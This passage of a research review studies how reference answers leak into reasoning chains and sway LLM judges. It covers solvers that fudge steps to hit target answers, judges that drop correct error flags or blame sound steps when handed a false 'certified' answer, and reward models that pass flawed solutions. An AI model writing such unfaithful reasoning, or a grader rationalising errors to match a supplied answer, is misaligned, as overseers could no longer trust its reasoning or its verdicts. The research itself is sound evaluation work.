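| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction to hide the answer slightly reduced the number of answer words in the chain but increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues attribute the increase to the solver having to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it. The answer determines which words the solver must avoid, so it still influences the solver's choices where no answer words appear. For example, a solver might write "the simplified value" where it would otherwise write 1/4. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's ironic process theory, which says that trying not to think of a white bear makes it harder to put out of mind.

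The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Trajectory anchoring shows that the answer makes the text easier to predict, but it doesn't show that the model is monitoring itself. The increase was also much smaller on a second model, Qwen3-8B, where the score rose from 49.6 to 50.8, or to 50.4 with the threat. Peng and colleagues also found an apparent increase on an earlier measure, which they have since dropped, but it largely disappeared after they recalibrated the measure against answer-blind chains. There is stronger evidence that hiding the answer did not make chains noticeably less dependent on it.

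Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 graded 500 chains per method, without seeing the answer, on whether the reasoning could stand on its own. Hiding the answer raised the mean grade only slightly, from 4.38 to 4.44 with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.58 to 3.69 with GPT-5.4. These differences are only about 1.1 and 1.4 standard errors if the groups are treated as independent samples. The test included no chains written without the answer, so it cannot show whether giving the answer to the model that wrote the chains raised their grades.

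### Students trained on chains written backwards

Peng and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write such chains for 100,000 chatbot queries, then trained smaller models on the results to see what they would learn. The table shows the scores of one of these models, Qwen3-8B. ArenaHard consists of open-ended requests, MultiChallenge of conversations with several turns, AIME 2025 of competition mathematics, and GPQA-Diamond of difficult science questions.

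| Chains used for training | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | Not reported | 70.0 | 58.1 |
| Neutral prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 | 49.5 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| The same, with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 51.2 |
| Outline first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 | 53.2 |
| Outline first, from a teacher trained to write outlines | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 | 56.6 |

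Hiding the answer improved the student's results slightly on single requests but lowered them by up to 5 points on longer conversations. Chains that began with an outline gave better results on all four tests.

The most striking result is the fall on AIME from 70.0 to 33.3. Peng and colleagues attribute it to a confident, linear style of reasoning that works when the writer can see the answer but fails for a student that can't. They also note that few of the training queries resembled competition mathematics. The experiment did not test whether training on chains written without the answer, for the same queries, might have lowered the score too.

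The paper does make that comparison on ArenaHard, with a smaller set of 16,000 queries. With Qwen3-Max-Preview as the teacher, students trained on its ordinary chains, written without seeing the answer, scored 45.2, and those trained on neutral backward chains scored 44.0. With Kimi2.5 as the teacher, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. In this setting, training on backward chains lowered scores by only 1.2 to 2.4 points, much less than one might expect from the AIME figures.

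### Chains that have to reach a wrong answer

Reasoning that a solver has forced to fit a target answer is easier to spot when that answer is wrong. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic examples of pupils' errors for testing tutoring software. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a word problem and a wrong answer, and asked it to write as a seventh-grader whose single mistake led naturally to that answer.

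Often it solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step to reach the target. Ikram and colleagues call this pattern "correct-then-fudge". In one problem, Julia buys a package of plastic spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3, and 12 are left. The chain ran as follows:

1. If the package held *x* spoons, then *x* − 3 + 5 = 12.
2. Therefore *x* = 10, which is correct.
3. But since she used 3 of her original spoons, the package held 10 − 6 = 4.

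The required wrong answer was 4. The 6 in step 3 does not come from the problem and serves only to get from 10 to 4.

Another model, gpt-oss-120b, graded 26,584 such chains for realism from 1 to 5, giving 67.3% a 5 and 23.8% a 1. The lowest grade covered fudged endings, incoherent arithmetic and other reasoning untypical of the age group, so the share of fudged chains alone is unknown. The judge also missed some fudged chains. In one that passed the filters, the chain correctly works out that a driver needs to average 90 miles per hour for the rest of a journey, but then gives the required speed as 60 because the driver has already been travelling at 60. The judge accepted this chain even though its prompt included both the correct answer and the intended wrong one.

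Ikram and colleagues also tested the chains in a way that does not depend on how plausible they look. They removed each chain's final line and had a small model continue the reasoning without correcting any errors. The model reached the intended wrong answer for only 42.9% of the chains. Some failures were due to the small model, which reached the expected answer on only 70.2% of its original test set. Even so, a high realism grade was not good evidence that a chain's steps led to its answer.

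The same kind of fudge would be harder to spot if the target were correct, because the final answer would match the reference. A solver might make a mistake dividing 64 by 16, get 1/3, and then change the result to the 1/4 it had been shown. The chain about Billy and the train station has this form. This is probably less common with correct targets, because a capable solver can often derive the right answer without forcing it, but this experiment does not measure how often it happens.

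### Earlier work on explanations that leak the answer

The problem is older than long reasoning chains. From about 2018, researchers trained small models to add a one-sentence explanation, often called a free-text rationale, to each answer. They usually scored these explanations by their similarity to ones people wrote. An explanation could score well without showing why the model chose its answer.

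Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, instead asked how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. This property is called simulatability. The output is whatever the model answered, even if that was wrong. For *N* questions *x*, outputs *ŷ* and explanations *e*,

Simulatability = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*ŷ* | *x*, *e*]

where 1[*ŷ* | *x*, *e*] is 1 if an observer with the question and explanation predicts the output correctly, and 0 otherwise. The observer was usually another small model.

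An explanation can score well here for two bad reasons. The output may be easy to guess from the question, or the explanation may simply state it. Hase and colleagues therefore subtract the observer's success with the question alone. They also have the observer guess from the explanation alone, and count the explanation as leaking if that guess is correct. They average the gain separately for the leaking and non-leaking groups, with *n*₁ and *n*₀ cases, and give the two groups equal weight:

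LAS₁ = (1/*n*₁) × Σ over leaking cases (1[*ŷ* | *x*, *e*] − 1[*ŷ* | *x*])

LAS₀ = (1/*n*₀) × Σ over non-leaking cases (1[*ŷ* | *x*, *e*] − 1[*ŷ* | *x*])

LAS = ½ × (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the output. In the leaking group, the observer correctly predicts 60 outputs from the question alone and all 80 with the explanation, so LAS₁ = 20/80 = 0.25. In the other group, it correctly predicts 10 of 20 from the question alone and only 8 with the explanation, so LAS₀ = −2/20 = −0.10. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 88%, a gain of 18 points, but LAS is ½ × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.075, or 7.5 points. The overall gain hides the fact that the non-leaking explanations mislead the observer.

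Hase and colleagues compared what they call reasoning models, which wrote explanations from the question alone, with rationalising models, which also received an answer to explain. They tested two designs of each, one with separate models trained to explain and to answer, and one with a single model trained to do both. The table shows LAS in percentage points on CommonsenseQA and on SNLI, the sentence pairs on which eSNLI is based.

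| Writer of the explanation | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models, reasoning | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Separate models, rationalising | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| Single model, reasoning | −7.1 | −15.8 |
| Single model, rationalising | −1.3 | 4.3 |
| People | 14.7 | 4.3 |

The rationalising version scored higher in all four comparisons, although the confidence intervals overlap in one, the single-model design on CommonsenseQA. An explanation written for a particular answer fits that answer better, even after the correction for leakage. This helps to predict what a model will answer, but it does not make the reasoning valid. For example, "the sixes cancel" is a useful clue that a model will answer 1/4, even though the step is invalid.

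Crowd workers also rated the explanations on a five-point scale, and their 902 ratings did not correlate with LAS. The strongest predictor of a rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. In a regression with all three of the observer's predictions, leakage was associated with a rating 0.21 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 points higher on SNLI. The workers may not have been rewarding leakage itself, because good explanations usually reveal the answer too. Hase and colleagues estimated that 85% of the human-written explanations on CommonsenseQA and 97% of those on SNLI did so.

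Later metrics tried to measure what an explanation adds beyond the answer. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *REV*, compared each explanation *r* with an empty one, *b*, that only combines the question and answer in a sentence, such as "16/64 simplifies to 1/4". For an answer *y*,

REV = log *p*(*y* | *r*, *b*) − log *p*(*y* | *b*)

The two probabilities come from separately trained models. Repeating the answer should add nothing to the score, because *b* already contains it. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that leakage could still distort such scores, for instance when an explanation paraphrased the answer. Its method uses a small model to find the words that reveal the answer, creates versions with those words changed, and trains the evaluating model to rely on information that remains useful across the versions.

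These metrics date from a time of short explanations and classification tasks, and they need evaluation models trained for each dataset. Their use of a baseline is still relevant to judging long chains, because a chain should not score higher for text that only restates the answer, as happened when ROSCOE rewarded copied options on CosmosQA. The crowd ratings also give reason to suspect that a judge told only vaguely to grade quality might favour such text. Correcting for leakage does not test whether a step is true, however.

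## Giving the judge the reference answer

A judge can have the reference answer even if the solver never saw it. The chain is then an ordinary attempt at the problem, and any change in its grade comes from the judge. Yeadon and colleagues studied this case by having eight models check their 237 physics chains for errors, with and without the answer. Separate ground-truth labels showed whether each final answer was right and which step was the first false one.

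### The chains and the standard

The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to challenge AI models. Yeadon and colleagues kept the physics questions that had no images, had one exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning. Of these 99, they used 9 to develop their annotation rules and dropped another 11 during labelling. Some of those dropped were inconsistent, and others had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question on metal fatigue depended on the maximum number of load cycles, which the reference answer assumed was 10⁷, although 10⁶ is equally standard.

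GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one chain for each of the other 79 questions without access to the answers, using numbered steps with one operation per step. The models made the errors in these chains while solving the questions, whereas GPT-4o inserted the errors in PRMBench.

Physicists annotated 174 of the chains. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 then produced its own labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after reading everything. Where the physicists and the models disagreed, the lead author chose between their labels without knowing which came from the physicists.

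The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6% of the chains that both had labelled, and on whether the chain contained an error for 79.3%. When both named a first false step, they picked the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance. The lead author therefore decided a label for 42 chains, including 16 of the 24 flawed chains with correct answers.

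All the annotators could see the reference answer, so their labels may count some flawed chains as error-free. A judge that also sees the answer and misses the same errors would then be scored as correct on those chains.

### What the judges saw

The experiment varied what the judge knew about the answer and how far the prompt vouched for it.

| Condition | What the judge received |
|---|---|
| No answer | The problem, the whole chain and the rules for what counts as an error |
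| Unverified answer | The problem, chain and rules, plus the reference answer as a proposal that might be wrong |
| Certified answer | The problem, chain and rules, plus the reference answer as known to be correct |
| Answer revealed after a verdict | Its own earlier verdict without the answer, then the certified answer and a chance to revise |
| Reconsideration | Its own earlier verdict without the answer, then a chance to revise but still no answer |

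The reconsideration condition is a control, since models often change a verdict just because they are asked to look again. A separate condition that showed the chain one step at a time gave the weakest results.

In all five conditions in the table, the judge reported whether any step contained an error, which step contained the first error, and how likely an error was, and gave a one-sentence reason. Every prompt that included the answer also included a warning that a chain can end correctly and still contain a false step. Ling and colleagues' prompts lacked this warning.

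The judges ranged from old models to some of the strongest available in mid-2026. Without the reference answer, half of them did little better than chance.

| Judge, without the answer | Flawed chains flagged | Clean chains passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 38.0% | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 73.6% | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.8% | 54.3% | 0.595 |
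| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 89.9% | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 0.844 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged almost every chain, so it caught almost all the flawed ones. Kimi K3 ran with little reasoning to save money, so its score understates what it can do. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded some chains it had written itself, and Claude Fable 5 graded some from a related model. Neither treated those chains significantly differently from the rest, although the samples were too small to detect a moderate bias.

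### The overall gain

The reference answer made the average judge look much better.

| Condition | Balanced accuracy | First-error localisation |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Unverified answer | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Certified answer | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Answer revealed after a verdict | 0.783 | 0.418 |

Judges given the certified answer flagged 83.6% of the flawed chains, up from 61.9%, and passed 75.7% of the clean ones, up from 65.5%. Nearly half of the gain in balanced accuracy came from including the answer in the prompt, even with an instruction not to assume it was correct, and the rest came from certifying it.

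The gain looks less impressive beside the simple rule of flagging a chain exactly when its final answer differs from the reference answer. The rule flags the 83 chains with wrong answers out of 107 flawed chains, and passes all 130 clean ones:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (83/107 + 130/130) = ½ × (0.776 + 1) = 0.888

The rule doesn't use the reasoning steps, yet it scores 0.09 higher than the average answer-aware judge and also outperforms Claude Fable 5, the best judge without the answer. A balanced accuracy of 0.796 therefore doesn't prove that a judge checked any reasoning, because a judge could reach it by only comparing final answers, even with some mistakes.

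### Where the gain came from

Yeadon and colleagues next separated the chains by whether their final answers were correct. The table shows the average share that the judges flagged.

| Chains | Number | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the certified answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 83 | 0.653 | 0.951 | +0.299 |
| Correct answer, flawed steps | 24 | 0.521 | 0.438 | −0.083 |
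| Correct answer, sound steps | 130 | 0.345 | 0.243 | −0.102 |

The chains with wrong answers account for the entire rise in errors caught. They make up 83 of the 107 flawed chains and so contribute 83/107 × 0.299 = +0.232. The other 24 contribute 24/107 × (−0.083) = −0.019. The sum, 0.213, is slightly below the reported rise of 0.217 because the split leaves out chains for which a judge gave no usable verdict in one of the conditions.

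Giving judges the certified answer also removed most of the difference between weak and strong judges on chains with wrong answers. Qwen3-32B, which was near chance without the certified answer, flagged 96.2% of these chains with it, and Claude Fable 5 flagged 98.8%. Comparing two final answers takes much less skill than finding a mistake in a physics derivation.

On chains with correct answers, the judges flagged fewer of the flawed ones and fewer of the sound ones, by similar amounts. They became more lenient but not much better at telling the two apart, as balanced accuracy within this group rose only from 0.586 to 0.597. The leniency corrected overly harsh verdicts on sound chains but inflated the verdicts on flawed ones.

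The size of that inflation is uncertain. A change of −0.083 is two chains out of 24 for the average judge, and the 95% interval runs from −0.196 to +0.030, so the data also fit no change or a slight improvement. The share flagged fell for six judges, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for one. The interval does rule out an improvement close to the one on chains with wrong answers.

The difference between the two changes is much better established. It is 0.299 − (−0.083) = 0.382, with an interval from 0.256 to 0.506, and is positive for all eight judges. If the judges were independent and each equally likely to show a positive or a negative difference, the chance that all eight would agree in sign would be 2 × (½)⁸ = 0.0078. The judges are not independent, so this figure describes the consistency of this panel and does not predict how another judge would behave.

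Yeadon and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling whole questions, because the three chains for one question share its difficulty and its answer. The significance tests in Ling and colleagues' pilot did not account for related scores. One contamination occurred in the physics experiment, when the lead author accidentally consulted Claude Fable 5, one of the judges, on about three disputed labels. Without that judge, the difference rises to 0.415.

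The physics results also suggest why Ling and colleagues found little change when they gave their judges the answer. If many of the altered solutions in PRMBench still end in the correct answer, the judges could not have detected the errors in them by comparing answers.

### Judges that had already committed themselves

Some conditions asked for a second verdict after the prompt revealed the answer. Of the chains they had previously passed, judges then flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers but only 18.0% of the flawed ones with correct answers. The prompt for the second verdict repeated the warning about correct answers and false steps.

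Judges also withdrew flags more often when shown the answer. On clean chains, revealing the answer raised the withdrawal rate by 0.414 over the reconsideration control, and these withdrawals were correct. It also raised the rate by 0.189 on flawed chains with correct answers, where judges were retracting accurate verdicts. A judge that used the answer only as evidence about the conclusion would have little reason to withdraw a flag from a chain with a real error.

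The stronger judges tended to separate the two cases better. Among judges with at least ten observations of each kind, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the clearest difference, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B withdrew flags at about the same rate whether or not the chain had an error. Across all eight judges, the difference had a rank correlation of 0.64 with balanced accuracy when the judge was not given the answer. This is only suggestive, because there are few judges and some have very few observations.

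### How serious the hidden errors were

Much of the argument depends on the 24 flawed chains with correct answers, so it matters what was wrong with them. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the errors by their role in the solution.

| Role of the error | Chains | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver repaired it, or made it while exploring | 8 | 0.453 | 0.359 |
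| False side claim | 7 | 0.446 | 0.375 |
| Wrong calculation that left the result unchanged | 7 | 0.571 | 0.554 |
| Failure in the argument for the answer | 2 | 0.875 | 0.562 |

One repaired error concerned the Choi rank, the smallest number of operators needed to describe a quantum process. The solver stated that a process had rank one. Several steps later it calculated the rank properly, got a different number, and continued from there to the correct answer.

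One chain, about a wave passing through a slab whose properties change over time, contained a false side claim. The solver only had to find the amplitude of the outgoing wave and did so correctly, but also treated the wavelength as fixed, when the boundary fixes the frequency instead. This error affects the wave's phase but not its amplitude.

In one of the wrong calculations, the solver used an incorrect factor in two sums. The mistake multiplied each sum by the same extra number, either 1 or −1. The final expression multiplied the sums together, so the two extra numbers multiplied to 1 and did not affect the result.

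Only two chains resemble the invalid cancellation in 16/64, where the argument fails but the answer is right. One question asked in part whether a violin's resonance frequency moves up or down when a mute sits on the bridge. The solver correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The solver wrongly argued that every non-zero value occurs exactly twice. One of its supposed pairs is actually two different values, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so its count was correct.

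A teacher might reasonably ignore many of the other 22 errors. Under a rule that forgives repaired mistakes, such as the one in *OPV*, some of the chains in the first row would count as clean, and passing them would be no fault in a judge. Removing that row makes little difference to the result, however. For the other 16 chains, the average change is

(7 × (−0.071) + 7 × (−0.017) + 2 × (−0.313)) / 16 ≈ −0.078

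which is almost the same as the −0.083 for all 24.

The share of verdicts that flagged an error fell most for the two chains with failed arguments. Eight judges assessed both chains, and the shares in the table correspond to 14 flags out of 16 verdicts without the reference answer and 9 out of 16 with it. We would expect this fall if seeing the correct answer made judges miss serious errors, but two chains are too few to establish that. The most useful addition to the experiment would be more chains that have failed arguments but correct answers.

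### Where judges placed the error

First-error localisation rose from 0.261 to 0.379, so the answer did more than help judges decide whether an error existed. Part of this rise is luck, because a judge that flags more chains will hit the right step more often even if it points at random. Yeadon and colleagues corrected for this with

Skill = (*L* − *L*_chance) / (1 − *L*_chance)

where *L* is the localisation score and *L*_chance is the score from placing the same flags on random steps. Skill is 0 for random placement and 1 for perfect placement. It rose from 0.199 to 0.306, which means that the chance score rose from about 0.08 to 0.11 and that most of the improvement was real.

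Ambiguous labels do not explain it either. On 19 chains where the physicists, the models and the final standard agreed on the first error, localisation rose from 0.382 to 0.632. These chains probably contain the clearest errors in the set, so the higher scores do not generalise to the rest.

Still, the judges were much better at detecting flawed chains than at locating the error. Without the answer, they identified the faulty step in about 42% of the flawed chains they flagged (0.261/0.619). With the certified answer, they did so in about 45% (0.379/0.836). The localisation score therefore rose largely because the judges flagged more flawed chains, and only slightly because they located the error more often in the chains they flagged.

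Many of the extra flags were on steps after the true first error. The share of errors that judges missed fell from 38.3% to 16.5%, but flags on these later steps rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. A judge that noticed a wrong conclusion and worked backwards would produce this pattern, since it would reach the consequences of an error before the error itself. The experiment does not show whether the judges did this.

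Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave the judge a complete correct solution to each maths problem, which is more help than the reference answer alone. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy at locating errors only from 54.5% to 63.6% on school-level problems, and from 39.3% to 43.7% on harder ones.

### Changing only the certified answer

In the comparisons so far, chains with right answers also had different errors from chains with wrong answers. Mistakes that lead to a wrong answer may be more serious and easier to spot than those that don't. Yeadon and colleagues removed this difference with a swap test, which keeps the chain identical and changes only the answer in the judge's prompt.

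A solver might divide the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16, miscalculate 64 ÷ 16 as 3, and get 1/3. If the prompt gives the true answer, 1/4, the judge can tell from the mismatch alone that the chain contains an error. In the swapped version, the prompt gives 1/3 as the correct answer, so the chain matches it despite the same division error.

Telling the judges that a chain's wrong answer was correct lowered the share of chains they flagged by 65.9 percentage points compared with giving them the true answer, and by 38.9 points compared with giving them no answer. Based on the levels in the main experiment, they flagged only 26% to 29% of these chains, all of which had an error in their steps and a wrong conclusion.

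This is the clearest inflation in the experiment. The steps had the same merit in both versions, but a matching answer made judges far more willing to pass them. The evidence is also stronger than that from the 24 chains, because it comes from the much larger group of chains with wrong answers, where errors generally affected the final answer.

A reference answer can also lower the judged quality of good reasoning, as well as raise that of bad reasoning. When the prompt presented a false answer as correct, and that answer conflicted with the correct answer of a clean chain, the share of chains flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In the main experiment, judges given the true answer flagged about 24% of clean chains, so a rise from that level would bring the share to roughly four in five.

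These figures measure how sensitive judges are to the supplied answer, not how often they err in ordinary grading, where the certified answer is usually true and a judge has some reason to trust it. The prompt described a false statement as known to be correct, and a judge that accepts this may reasonably discount its own objections to a chain that agrees with the statement. But the swap changed only the supplied answer, so the change in verdict came from that answer.

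### From the supplied answer to single steps

The swap test shows that the supplied answer changed the judge's verdicts on individual steps as well as on the conclusion. In principle, a judge could use the answer only to assess the conclusion and still report every false step it found.

Yeadon and colleagues looked at 177 chains with wrong answers in which a judge had correctly identified the first error without seeing the reference answer. Judges passed 98 of these chains (55%) when told that the chain's wrong answer was correct, and 2 when told the true answer.

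In the 16/64 example, this is like a judge that first objects that 64 ÷ 16 is 4, then accepts the division once it learns that the official answer is 1/3. Lack of ability does not explain these 98 cases, since the same judge had already found the same error in the same text. Random variation does not explain them well either, because seven of the eight judges ran at the setting that makes their output most repeatable. The 2 cases under the true answer do not measure that variation exactly, since a conflict with the true answer gives a judge an extra reason to keep its flag.

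The false alarms on clean chains show the same leak in reverse. When the answer certified as correct is false, it conflicts only with the chain's conclusion, so a careful judge might flag the conclusion or report finding no false step. Yet 82.9% of the new false alarms named an interior step, so the judges were blaming sound reasoning for a disagreement about the final answer.

Most steps are interior, so the high percentage does not mean that judges preferred them. In a chain of ten steps, a random choice would land on an interior step 80% of the time. But anyone reading these verdicts would see an objection to a specific step, with a sentence of explanation, and no sign that the objection had started from the supplied answer.

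A false certificate changed the verdicts even of strong judges that were good at checking physics without the answer. Yet when the revealed answer was true, stronger judges had seemed better at keeping valid objections. A judge's results with true reference answers are therefore a poor guide to what it will do with a false one.

### When judges ignore the answer instead

Judges do not always defer to the answer in their prompt. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether responses to short factual questions matched a supplied reference answer. For some questions, the researchers replaced the reference with a different name or term and wrote a response that agreed with it. The judges should have accepted these responses, because their only task was to compare the two, but they did not always do so.

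Many judges rejected the replacement answer because they had trouble setting aside what they already believed. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%, which is below chance. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge would have given itself. It was also smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model's beliefs are likely to be weaker.

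This helps reconcile the two studies. Most models are reliable enough on many basic scientific facts to reject a false reference. On a long derivation from Humanity's Last Exam, a judge may have no firm answer of its own and so readily accept the supplied one. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two experiments used different judges and instructions.

The judge's task also matters. GPT-5's accuracy on the same science questions fell by only 2.3 points, because it nearly always compared the response with the reference as instructed. That is the right behaviour when the task is to compare answers, but the physics judges had to find false steps, and accepting the supplied answer so readily was a weakness there.

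### How often a certified answer is false

Tests also contain reference answers that are false by accident, unlike the deliberately false certificates in the swap test. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. They reported these to the organisers and used corrected answers to label the chains.

A larger audit found still more faults. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) took a set of 202 physics questions from the same source and had physicists examine the 98 for which the grader had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6-Sol. The physicists, each working within their own speciality, attributed 86 of the 98 failures to a faulty question or reference answer, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model.

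The 86 include ambiguous questions and missing assumptions as well as wrong reference answers, so they are not directly comparable with the 16. They also do not represent the whole set, because the physicists checked only questions that the model appeared to have failed. Even so, when this model's answer conflicted with the reference, the test was more than ten times as likely to be at fault as the model.

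For an answer-aware judge, such questions resemble the swap in which a false answer conflicts with a clean chain. The solver reasons correctly, but the prompt presents a different answer as correct, so the judge looks for a faulty step. In earlier work on marking, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, the same group (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) found that false worked solutions made judges' marks less accurate, which suggests a similar risk with longer references. As solvers improve, more of their apparent failures will come from faults in the test, and the reference answer will mislead judges most often on the chains where it changes their verdict.

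## When the judge works out the answer for itself

Removing the reference answer from the prompt protects a judge from false references, but the chain still shows an answer, and on an easy question the judge can work out its own. It can be hard to get a judge to set its own answer aside. The judges that Lee and colleagues tested kept relying on their own beliefs over the reference, even when told to reason first or given more detailed instructions.

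This complicates any comparison of grading with and without the answer. Suppose that knowing the correct answer raises a judge's score for a flawed chain by Δ points, wherever the answer comes from, and that the judge finds it unaided with probability *p*. Adding the reference answer then changes the average score by only

Measured judge effect = (1 − *p*) × Δ

If Δ is 2 points and *p* is 0.95, the measured effect is only 0.1 points, because the answer-blind score is already inflated by 1.9. The mostly null results that Ling and colleagues found on PRMBench could therefore mean that the answer has no influence, or that the judges had already worked it out themselves. A better test uses problems the judge can solve and chains that reach the correct answer despite a known flaw.

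### Planting flaws behind correct answers

Sun, Yeo and colleagues built such a dataset, Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning, for *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. It contains 1,001 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and PROCESSBENCH, each with the original answer and one of four types of planted flaw.

The judges' instructions include this example problem. In a class of 24 students, half are reading, a third are playing board games and the rest are catching up on homework. How many are catching up? A sound solution computes 24/2 = 12, 24/3 = 8, 12 + 8 = 20 and 24 − 20 = 4.

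| Flaw | What changes | Applied to the class problem | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premises | The question loses a fact that the solution uses | The question no longer gives the size of the class or the fractions | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | The steps appear in random order | The solution starts with 24 − 20 = 4 and only later explains the 20 | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | The solution loses an essential step | The solution never adds 12 and 8 | 228 |
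| Circular reasoning | The solution asserts the answer without deriving it | The solution declares that 4 is the only number consistent with the class | 256 |

One control set has 861 solutions with sound reasoning and correct answers. The other has 861 solutions, written by Gemini 3 Flash, with flawed reasoning and wrong answers. The judges graded every solution from 0 to 3 without a reference answer, and only a 3 counted as a pass.

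Sun and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, four models built for scoring, and 195 people. The table shows how often each group graded correctly, with the range across models.

| Judges | Correct answer, flawed steps | Correct answer, sound steps | Wrong answer, flawed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine reasoning models | 25.2% to 83.4% | 90.5% to 96.6% | 97.4% to 99.9% |
| Four scoring models | 41.6% to 67.8% | 79.3% to 89.8% | 69.5% to 93.8% |
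| People | 74.5% | 83.1% | 80.3% |

The reasoning models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves. Yet OpenAI's o1 flagged only 25.2% of the flawed solutions that had correct answers, and GPT-5 flagged 51.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 reached 83.4%, so the weakness is smaller in newer models but still present.

A judge that only checked answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on the solutions with correct answers. In the table, GPT-5 ranges from 0.71 to 0.74 and Claude Fable 5 from 0.87 to 0.90, so both must have responded to the steps to some extent. Performance also depended on the type of flaw. Most models caught circular reasoning, many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing.

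Three of the four scoring models are process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a chain. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, fails a solution if any step scores below 0.5. It flagged 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with correct answers. Among the flawed solutions with correct answers, it flagged 91% of the circular ones and 49% of those with a missing step. When it missed a flaw, its lowest step score averaged above 0.8, much as it did for sound solutions.

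This model outputs scores without first writing its own solution, so a judge can fail in this way without visibly solving the problem. Sun and colleagues suggest that such models may give too little weight to earlier steps. Each step left in a shuffled or shortened solution can be true by itself. Sun and colleagues also suspect that training labels derived from final answers contribute.

### How people compare

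The 195 participants were US adults with at least a secondary education. Each attempted three problems and graded nine solutions to other problems, with a small bonus for every correct response. They solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions that reached correct answers.

A correct answer seems to have distracted people less than it did most models. People's accuracy on flawed solutions was 5.8 points lower when the answer was correct. The difference was at least 45.8 points for GPT-5 and at least 14 points for Claude Fable 5.

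The comparison favours people in some ways. People graded only problems based on GSM8K, while the models also graded competition problems and did worse on them. People also wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions, so some of their success with flawed ones may come from a general tendency to find fault. Their balanced accuracy on solutions with correct answers was 0.79, higher than GPT-5's and lower than Claude Fable 5's.

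Lack of effort does not explain the models' failures, because they wrote more tokens when grading these flawed solutions than when solving problems. People, in contrast, spent less time grading than solving.

### What judges write before the verdict

In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. To find the distance between the stops, a solver can subtract 20 from 60 to get 40, then subtract 15 to get 25. The flawed solution goes straight from 40 to 25. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the solution never mentioned the 15 miles but that the student must have done the subtraction internally, and it gave full marks.

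Sun and colleagues use the term "forced rationalisation" for when a judge sees something odd and invents a justification for it. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the judges' written reasoning by whether the judge solved the problem first or went through the steps directly, and by whether it missed, rationalised or penalised the flaw. Judges often solved the problem first and confirmed that their answer matched the solution's. Rationalisation largely disappeared when the solution's answer was wrong.

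These labels are only rough. On 100 examples that people also classified, Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with them about the judge's method in 73 cases. Chance would produce about 51 agreements, so the chance-corrected agreement is (0.73 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.45. Haiku put 47 of the examples in the solve-first category, while people put 38 there. For closed models, Haiku saw only summaries of the reasoning.

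The definition of solving first in the annotator's instructions includes glossing over the student's steps afterwards. Any link between solving first and missing the flaw is therefore partly built into the labels.

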